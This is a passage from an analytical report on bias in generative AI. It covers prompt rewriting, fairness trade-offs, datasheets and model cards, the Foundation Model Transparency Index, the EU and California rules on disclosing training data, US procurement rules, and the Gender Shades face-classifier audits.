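Suppose the company notices that only 4.4% of the doctors in its pictures are women and adds prompt rewriting. If the rewriter adds "a woman" to about 48% of requests for a doctor, and the model always follows the added words, about half the pictures will show women. Anyone who tests only the outputs will find nothing wrong, though tuning and sampling are as skewed as before. The skew will reappear wherever the rewriter doesn't act, perhaps in requests for "a surgeon" or when customers use the model without the rewriter.

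The rewriter also changes the effect of a repair. If an engineer removes the skews from both tuning and sampling but leaves the rewriter on, women's share rises from 50% to about 63%. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the repair had introduced a bias towards women. Before the company added the rewriter, correcting sampling alone would have raised women's share by about 13 points, but now it would raise it by only 7.

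Tracing can therefore show how a particular change would affect a particular system, which is what an engineer needs to know to choose a repair. It can't always attribute the bias to a single stage. In the invented model, correcting either tuning or sampling would increase the share of women, but neither correction alone would bring it back to 30%.

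## The argument for opening each stage to inspection

An engineer inside the company can switch off the prompt rewriter and find the skews behind it. A customer, a journalist or a regulator usually can't, because the company keeps the data, the checkpoints and the hidden instructions to itself. Many writers on AI therefore want developers to open every stage to inspection. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

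1. No distribution of outputs is neutral for everyone.
2. Every stage of building and running a system involves choices that affect the outputs.
3. Outputs alone don't show which choice is responsible for a skew.
4. People who can see the choices can correct them, contest them or avoid the product.
5. So inspection is a practical way to manage bias, even though nobody can remove it completely.

Chris Pahl, chief privacy officer of Santa Clara County, California, defends most of this argument in an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He writes that no generative model can be free of bias, so companies should choose what matters most in each use, justify the choice, test it and publish it. The premise about outputs comes mainly from people who audit AI systems.

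### Whether any output is neutral

Pahl appeals to the mathematics of fairness. A central result comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They studied scores such as the estimated probability that a defendant will be arrested again, and three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

- Of the people in each group who score 30%, 30% are in fact rearrested, and likewise for every other score (calibration).
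- People who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are not rearrested also have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same rearrest rate. A little algebra shows why. Let μ be a group's rearrest rate, x the average score of its members who are rearrested, and y the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to μ, so

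μ = μx + (1 − μ)y, which gives y = (1 − x) × μ / (1 − μ)

Suppose two groups have rearrest rates of 50% and 20%, and the average risk score in each group equals its rearrest rate. If people who are later rearrested have an average score of 70% in both groups, then people who are never rearrested average 30% in the first group and 7.5% in the second, a fourfold difference.

The proof doesn't apply directly to a picture generator, because an invented doctor has no true outcome to compare with a score, but a simpler argument does. In the first section's example, women are 30% of doctors in the training images, 45% in the workforce and 50% under the norm of equal shares, and no single output share can equal all three.

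In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a general-purpose language model serves too many populations and purposes to satisfy even one demanding fairness measure across all of them. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help either. In one of their example sentences, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, and the sentence loses its point if her nationality is removed.

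Political neutrality is similarly difficult. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a moderate view is also a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects and thought neutral effects impossible. Grok illustrates the difference between aims and effects, since instructions that moved most of its answers to the right also moved about a third to the left.

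Fisher and colleagues still think a system can be more or less neutral, and they compare eight ways to move it closer to neutrality. These include refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, and labelling the bias of an answer or a whole system. They rate labelling well for clarity and user control but badly for safety and fairness, because a label doesn't remove the bias. This suggests that transparency alone may not make outputs fairer.

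Some outputs are more defensible than others, even though none is neutral. In the previous section's invented model, women were 4.4% of the doctors, which is below all three references. Raising their share to 30% would bring the pictures closer to all three. People would disagree only about where to stop between 30% and 50%.

### Whether every stage involves choices

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists places where developers' values enter a system, from training data and tokenization to fine-tuning, guardrails and system prompts. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) divides the life of a generative system into seven stages, from data collection to the period after release. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a legal article, focuses on training, where both human ratings and written principles put norms into the model.

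This premise has the most evidence. People decided that three upvotes on Reddit were enough to include a web page in the training data, and people also set the penalty that can turn a 60/40 preference into 98/2.

A developer's choice can have unintended effects. OpenAI's filter for sexual and violent pictures, for example, also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. A description of the filter would have sounded harmless, but the company's counts of words in the captions showed the effect. Inspection therefore has to cover the effects of each choice as well as the choice itself.

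### What outputs leave out

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

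Black-box access doesn't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Anthis and colleagues cite Google's AI-generated pictures of racially diverse historical figures. Outsiders complained that they had no information about the mechanism that produced them.

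*Epistemic Subordination* goes further, claiming that nobody can trace an output back to an identifiable source in the training data. This claim is too strong, because researchers with full access have found training documents that match outputs and have changed a bias by retraining. But it is nearly true for people who see only the outputs.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its planned AI law. According to Casper and colleagues, the company said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated, but it is partly right about the value of testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because it gives evidence about the actual system, whereas documents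 can be wrong or out of date. An auditor who read only Grok's published instructions would have missed a line that xAI blamed for the chatbot's praise of Hitler.

### What people can do with what they see

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, describe a program that judged how favourable reviews were and kept underrating Mexican restaurants. It relied on word associations learned from general web text, where "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. Knowing where these associations came from was key to finding the cause.

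Knowing what causes a bias doesn't always tell developers how to fix it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, imagine a developer who wants the share of women in generated pictures of each profession to match American labour statistics. Training on data with the same share of women isn't enough, and they know of no training method that reliably produces the chosen result. Developers tend to patch the outputs instead. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to DALL·E 2 users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's own skew in place.

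An engineer can still make progress by trial and error, for instance by raising the sampling temperature and counting the results again. This requires control of the system, which only the developer has unless the weights are public. Everyone else must contest the developer's choice or avoid the product.

Contesting a choice works only if someone has to answer the complaint, and avoiding a product requires an alternative. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, doubt that people have an alternative, because most developers pretrain on as much of the internet as they can. There is some evidence that documentation affects which models people choose. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads, though a model with more downloads isn't necessarily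 less biased.

### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

In 2018 and early 2019, three groups of researchers proposed standard documents for developers to publish.

| Document | Describes | What the developer writes down | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A language dataset | Why these texts; which variety of language; who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them, and in what setting | A full version and a summary of 60–100 words |
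| Datasheet | Any dataset | Its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and upkeep | More than fifty questions |
| Model card | A trained model | Its intended uses, how the developer tested it, and the results for different groups | One or two pages |

Bender and Friedman were reacting to a field in which researchers often didn't say what they had studied. In surveys of two conferences, between 33% and 81% of papers didn't name the language of their data, which always appeared to be English. A data statement would give the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of both the speakers and the annotators. Bender and Friedman thought writing one would take two or three hours once the developer had the information, and they said it wouldn't solve bias by itself.

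*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet, just as every electronic component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics. Several of its questions for dataset creators bear directly on bias: whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set and how they checked, which groups of people it identifies and in what proportions, and whether they kept the raw data from before cleaning. An outsider with the raw data could measure what a filter had removed.

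*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) calls for test results for each group and for combinations of groups. It explains the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which a court found that General Motors couldn't have discriminated against Black women because it employed many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in the factories.

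All three documents fit generative models imperfectly. Bender and Friedman concede that details about the speakers may be unavailable for text from the web, which supplies most of a language model's data. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe the training data, and they don't ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their two sample cards describe a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, both of which have error rates. A card for an image generator would have to report how often each group appears in the pictures generated from stated prompts, and name a reference for comparison.

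Full datasheets can also take too much work to write, which is why *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides them for only three popular datasets and uses a shorter format for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet.

None of the three formats has a heading for system prompts or prompt rewriting. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the process, with a documentation checklist for each of six stages. The last stage includes refusals and safeguards during use.

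### How much of the data a developer would have to show

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about data into five levels. Level 1 consists of descriptions, and level 2 gives access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, sources, processing steps, whether it includes personal or synthetic data | What kinds of material the developer says it used |
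| 1b: supply chain | How and from whom it collected or licensed the data, and who labelled it | Whose work and consent the data depended on |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no to "is this document in the dataset?" | Whether a particular book or web page is there |
| 2b: subset access | Part of the data | What the data looks like, and its proportions if the part is a large random sample |
| 2c: full access | All of it | Any count or search the outsider cares to run |

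They use the levels to show what they call the specification gap, the difference between a policy's stated goal and the disclosures it requires. A rule meant to prevent discrimination might require only a list of sources. But "web pages, books and licensed photographs" could accurately describe both a dataset in which 5% of the doctors are women and one in which half are.

According to Shen and colleagues, an auditor needs a sufficiently large random sample (2b) or all of the data (2c) to judge how representative a dataset is. Membership access (2a) isn't enough. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 web pictures of women doctors and 1,000 of men doctors, and learns that the dataset contains 300 of the pictures of women and 450 of the pictures of men. That suggests uneven collection, but it doesn't give women's share of the doctors in the dataset, which also depends on pictures the auditor didn't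 submit.

A random sample gives the share, but it may have to be enormous. If one training picture in 10,000 shows a doctor, a sample of a million pictures will contain about 100 doctors. If 30% of them are women, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Getting it below one point would take a sample of 100 million. The few dozen examples that a developer might choose for its website would be useless here, although they too would count as subset access.

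The developer could also count the doctors itself and publish the result, which would be a level 1a disclosure. That would be far cheaper and would not reveal anyone's photographs, but outsiders would have to trust the count.

### When the dataset is representative and the model isn't

Shen and colleagues also raise an objection to relying on data transparency at all. They argue that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

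The invented image model from the previous section illustrates both halves of the objection. If its training pictures had matched the workforce, with women as 45% of the doctors, tuning would still have halved the odds of showing a woman and sampling would have squared them, leaving women as 14% of the doctors in its output. An auditor who inspected only the dataset would have approved it. If women are instead 30% of the doctors in the data, but the developer counts each picture of a woman doctor about 1.9 times during training, the model learns as though the share were 45%. Its pictures will then match the workforce if the later stages add no skew, even though the same auditor would have found fault with the dataset.

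The objection is sound, but it only counts against inspecting the data and nothing else. If tuning and sampling can undo the benefits of a good dataset or correct for a bad one, an auditor needs to inspect those stages too. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can reweight examples within the training algorithm, where no current transparency requirement would reveal the change.

Opening the later stages also has drawbacks, since they contain much of what a company wants to hide from competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors access without publishing everything. Auditors could run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could add further protection. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody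 yet knows how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

Full disclosure also doesn't solve the problem that Biderman and colleagues raise, because a reader who knows every setting still can't calculate what the model will produce. The descriptions need to include measurements from running the same prompts on successive versions of the system. The table combines the proposals above with the kinds of evidence that can show where a skew arises.

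| Stage | What the developer would show | To whom | Question about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Sources, crawling rules, filters, and how much each filter removed by group | Everyone | Whom did collection and filtering leave out? |
| | A large random sample, or all the data | Researchers and regulators, under confidentiality where necessary | Are the published proportions correct? |
| Training process | Rating instructions, written principles, who the raters were, which models wrote synthetic examples | Everyone | Whose preferences did the model learn? |
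| | Checkpoints from before and after each step | Researchers and regulators | At which step did the skew appear? |
| Model design | Tokens needed per language, default sampling and guidance settings | Customers and researchers | Who pays more, and do the settings exaggerate a majority? |
| Controls at the time of use | System prompts, rewriting rules, subjects the product refuses | Users, and groups the rules mention | Did the answer come from the model or from the company's instructions? |
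| | A version with the controls switched off | Researchers and regulators | What do the controls add or hide? |
| Whole system | Output shares for stated prompts, with the reference named | Everyone | How far are the outputs from each reference? |

Some controls are poorly suited to full publication. A public list of blocked words, for example, would show abusive users which spellings to avoid. A company could instead publish the subjects the list covers and how often it blocks text about each group, and show the list itself only to auditors.

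### Who needs to see what

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should begin with the decision its readers have to make. Their advice is about corporate reports in general, but it applies equally well to bias.

**Users** usually have to decide within seconds whether to rely on an answer. Shen and colleagues compare complete data disclosures to the paperwork for American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and fail to stop predatory lending. For someone who asks for a picture of a doctor, a one-line notice that the company had added words to the request would be more useful than a complete disclosure.

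**Researchers** need the data, the checkpoints and permission to publish what they find. They also do much of the reading for everyone else. Shen and colleagues want transparency rules designed for such intermediaries, including journalists and nonprofits.

Regulators have to decide whether a company has broken a rule, so they need evidence they can check. A confidential inspection may serve them better than a public summary, but the public then has to rely on the regulators' judgment.

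**Affected groups** are the easiest to forget because they may never use the product. Bender and Friedman call such people indirect stakeholders. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards are better suited to practitioners and regulators. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets mainly for people who create and use datasets.

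Speakers of African American Language are one such group. A datasheet for C4 could have truthfully stated that Google deleted pages containing obscene words, but few of those speakers would have guessed that the rule removed a disproportionate share of text in their dialect.

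## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Companies mostly decide for themselves how much to disclose about their models, and they reveal more about how a model should behave than about how they built it. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The US government can ask its suppliers for documents, but these may never be made public.

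### How 13 companies scored

The broadest measurement of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, and the researchers wrote reports on six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from what those companies had already published.

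Researchers scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about what went into the model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its distribution and use. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A company that assigns staff to respond will therefore tend to outscore one that has published just as much but does not respond.

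The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want more information because they take on a model's risks when they build products on it. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the latest fall as a loss of progress. But part of the fall comes from changes to the questions. They kept only 9 of the old questions unchanged, adapted others into 36, and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the revised questions are stricter. For example, a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for, where a vague description used to be enough.

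The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy and computing power used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The 17-point drop combines all of these changes, so it's a poor measure of how much more secretive companies have become.

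A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. IBM could earn a point for publishing the mix of languages in its data even if the mix were badly skewed.

### What is public at each stage

Several of the index's topics roughly correspond to sources of bias, although it doesn't divide its questions that way. The table shows the average score for all 13 companies and the individual scores of six.

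| Topic (number of questions) | Average | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 31% | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 17% | 0% |
| Data properties (5) | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Model information (4) | 38% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Model behaviour policy (4) | 67% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

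The five questions on data properties cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could recreate it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size, and Writer disclosed the size and one other item. So at most two companies published the mix of languages, which is among the simplest facts about whom a dataset represents.

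Three further questions cover which data processing methods the company used, why it used them, and how it applied them. Processing matters for bias because it includes filtering. The published breakdown by major topic leaves these questions out, but some companies' results can be inferred from their other scores. IBM earned every point in the part of the index on what went into its model, so it must have answered all three. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points in that part, so they scored zero on processing. Anthropic earned at most three points there, all for data acquisition, so it also scored zero on processing.

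DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 overall, although anyone can download their models' weights. With the weights, outsiders can run a model without the company's controls, but they can't tell what data it was trained on. Fully open developers, such as OLMo's, also publish the training data. The Swiss AI Initiative has followed a similar policy with Apertus, a family of models with up to 70 billion weights.

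Closed developers usually describe their data in a sentence or a paragraph. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion article from a European think tank, reprints the only sentence in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 about where its training data came from. The sentence lists information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. Google's passage on Gemini 3 Pro is longer but no more specific. It lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and other data that Google had acquired or generated, but it doesn't name any datasets.

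**Training process.** About half of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each. Seven named the models their flagship was derived from, including any teacher model. This is useful because a student model can pick up its teacher's leanings from data that looks harmless.

The 12 questions on data acquisition include who wrote new examples for the model, what instructions they received, and how much the company paid them. OpenAI earned one point out of 12 and xAI none, so neither company can have disclosed much about the people who shaped its assistant's answers.

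Some companies publish the principles behind their training. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, a long document about Claude's intended character and values, which it rewrote in January 2026. In that version, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Both documents give outsiders a stated norm to compare the models' answers with, which bias tests often lack.

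Neither document shows how well the training worked, which comparisons were used to train the reward model, or how an AI rater interpreted a principle in a disputed case.

**Model design.** Six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on model information, which covers basic facts such as size and architecture. The index also covers whether a company discloses the quantization of the model it serves to customers. Quantization matters for bias because storing weights less precisely can change answers that the original model gave with low confidence.

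The index has no question specifically about default sampling settings or the number of tokens each language needs. Outsiders can sometimes measure token counts themselves. For example, OpenAI has published its tokenizers, so anyone can count how many more tokens a sentence needs in Odia than in English. But outsiders can't measure the temperature a chat app uses if the company keeps it secret.

Companies disclosed the most about controls, at least about the parts that the index covers. Its four questions on behaviour policy are about the behaviours a company permits or forbids, the style of answer it wants, its default system prompt, and whether users can see the text a model generates while reasoning. Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs answered all four.

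A company can earn the point for system prompts by publishing the default prompt for just one of the places where it offers the model. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began posting Grok's after the "white genocide" incident in May 2025. But published prompts aren't always complete, and Grok's was missing a line.

The index does not cover prompt rewriting or how often guardrails block text about different groups. Image generators depend heavily on rewriting. Midjourney, the only image company in the index, earned one of the four points on behaviour policy and none for what went into its model. Someone who wants to know why an image generator draws so few women doctors is therefore likely to find less information than someone with a similar question about a chatbot.

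### The European Union's training-data summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duty covers open-source models too, and that developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it began.

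Developers must use a six-page template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The first section covers the developer, the model and the general kinds of data. The second covers the data's sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers must also list the websites they took the most data from.

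*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks. An assessor scores each check 0, ½ or 1, and important checks count for more. The scores produce a transparency grade, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether people can find, understand and act on it.

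In January 2026, five months after the duty began, they found four summaries and one document that resembled a summary. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Apertus's summary scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The document that resembled a summary, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33.3% and 24.5%. The form required Microsoft to say whether it had used public data, but the company wrote instead that it followed all laws on personal information.

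One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores, with no disagreements recorded. Two assessors working independently would have tested the method better, but the gap of about 60 points between the best and worst documents is too large for scoring errors to explain. In the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that rich companies can surely complete a form that small open-source teams have managed.

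Once the AI Office could impose fines, the large companies complied, at least on paper. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries on 7 August. The group's running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80. It has graded 64 of them, including these:

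| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

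The list also has 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the group couldn't find one. They include IBM's Granite 4.1 and Writer's Palmyra X5, although IBM and Writer came first and second in the Transparency Index. The group describes this part of the list as preliminary. If it's right, a company can be unusually open overall and still not have filed the summary that European law requires. Kieran Maynard gives another reason not to treat filing as a sign of openness. Older models have until 2027, so whether a company has filed depends largely on when it last released a model.

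Some models can also earn a good grade more easily than others. Bria AI trains its image generator only on licensed pictures, and the template requires relatively little detail about those. Bria's summary earned a B+ and an A, but that doesn't mean the public knows who appears in the pictures.

The most serious gap in August was the list of websites, which the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab found no developer that had named the sites it crawled. Many developers named Common Crawl without saying which of its crawls they had used. This is a large omission for a study of bias, because the mix of regions has varied widely between crawls. Some wording was also too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.

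Companies have some reason to be vague, since several face lawsuits over the data they collected. Open Future suspects they also don't want full summaries to show that the major developers all use much the same public data. If they do, the summaries would reveal few trade secrets, but would also do little to explain why two companies' models have different biases.

The template mainly covers one of the four sources of bias, the dataset, and only part of it. It includes where the data came from, but its section on processing is about copyright and illegal content, not quality classifiers. It also covers a little of the training process, because developers have to name the models that generated synthetic data. It doesn't cover rating instructions, sampling settings or system prompts. Even a complete and accurate summary could therefore omit most of the reasons a model portrays doctors as men.

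The AI Act also requires developers to keep confidential technical documentation that is more detailed than what they disclose publicly. Under Annex XI, it must describe the model's architecture, its training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the developers filtered the data, and any methods they used to detect bias. The AI Office can demand this documentation, though developers of most open-source models are exempt. The documentation covers three of the four sources of bias. It largely leaves out the fourth, controls, because it describes the model and not each product that a company builds around it.

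### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law applies to generative systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and to anyone who substantially modifies such a system. It has narrow exemptions for security, aviation and national defence. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own websites, covering 12 topics listed in the law.

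| Subject | Topics |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; when it collected the data; when it first used the data |
| Content | Kinds of data; number of data points, as a range if necessary |
| Purpose | How the data serves the system's purpose |
| Rights and privacy | Copyright and other protected material; personal information; aggregate consumer information |
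| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any |

The processing topic is broader than the EU's because it covers any cleaning, including the removal of offensive or low-quality pages. But a developer could probably comply by writing that it had removed offensive pages to make the system safer. A similar statement about C4's word list would have left out the list's effect on African American Language.

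The first filings gave little detail. OpenAI's filing covers its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This list is close to a sentence OpenAI had already published about GPT-5, but OpenAI added synthetic data and disclosed that it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's filing also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

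xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also calls the law too vague. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which states have more freedom to require, and that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

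On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he rejected the property claim because xAI offered no proof of unique datasets or methods that disclosure would destroy, so a better-documented claim remains possible.

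xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend it for now, and the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins.

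The reasoning could still affect other laws. Under a doctrine named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, governments can require businesses to publish factual, uncontroversial information. xAI wants judges to limit the doctrine to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that narrowing it this way would cast doubt on newer California and New York laws about risks from the most advanced models, and potentially on disclosure rules well outside AI.

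California argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. The Institute for Law & AI points out, however, that the law doesn't require developers to report on bias or on their efforts to reduce it. Researchers supporting California went further than the state, telling the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This claim is overstated, since an auditor can measure a skew in the outputs without knowing anything about the data. The researchers' argument better supports letting them see the data than requiring a high-level summary, which doesn't contain the proportions they would need.

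AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training datasets, including whether and why they filtered the data, but not what effect the filtering had. It covers the training process only where that process uses data, such as answers from human trainers or synthetic examples. It doesn't cover model design or controls, so it would let xAI change Grok's political instructions without disclosing the change.

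The law has no penalties of its own. A legislative analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

Federal procurement rules focus mainly on what a model outputs and which instructions shape it, and much less on where its data came from. They began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

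Under the order's first principle, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. That choice is itself a political judgment, and a government with different views could use the same principle against different answers.

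A supplier can show that it complies with the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Under the order, officials must avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where they can.

The White House budget office gave the details in a memo of 11 December 2025. At a minimum, agencies should get a supplier's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask what the supplier did during and after pretraining, how it tested for bias, which controls it applies, and what changes other companies have made to the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

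In principle, these rules cover more than California's law or the EU's public summary. An agency that asks for everything in the memo could learn about the training process, the controls and, to some extent, the data. The rules cover model design least, because a standard model card may not describe tokenizers or sampling. But they apply only to companies that sell to the government, and the documents go to the agency. Members of the public who use the same model would have no right to see them.

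The order applies to language models, although one of its examples of biased AI is a system that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The neutrality principle would require a supplier to reveal a hidden instruction to diversify pictures, because that is a deliberate choice. The principle is much less suited to accidental bias. OpenAI did not intend its filter to remove women from DALL-E 2's training data, so a rule against intentional judgments would not have covered the filter.

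## Whether inspection reduces bias

A developer can file every document regulators ask for and still sell a biased model. Whether openness reduces bias depends on how people use what they find, and few researchers have measured that.

### What happened after outsiders looked

The best-measured case concerns programs that classify faces rather than generate them. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

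| Company | In the original audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

At the three companies in the original audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The auditors needed only the access any paying customer could get. They sent the companies the results in December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about six months.

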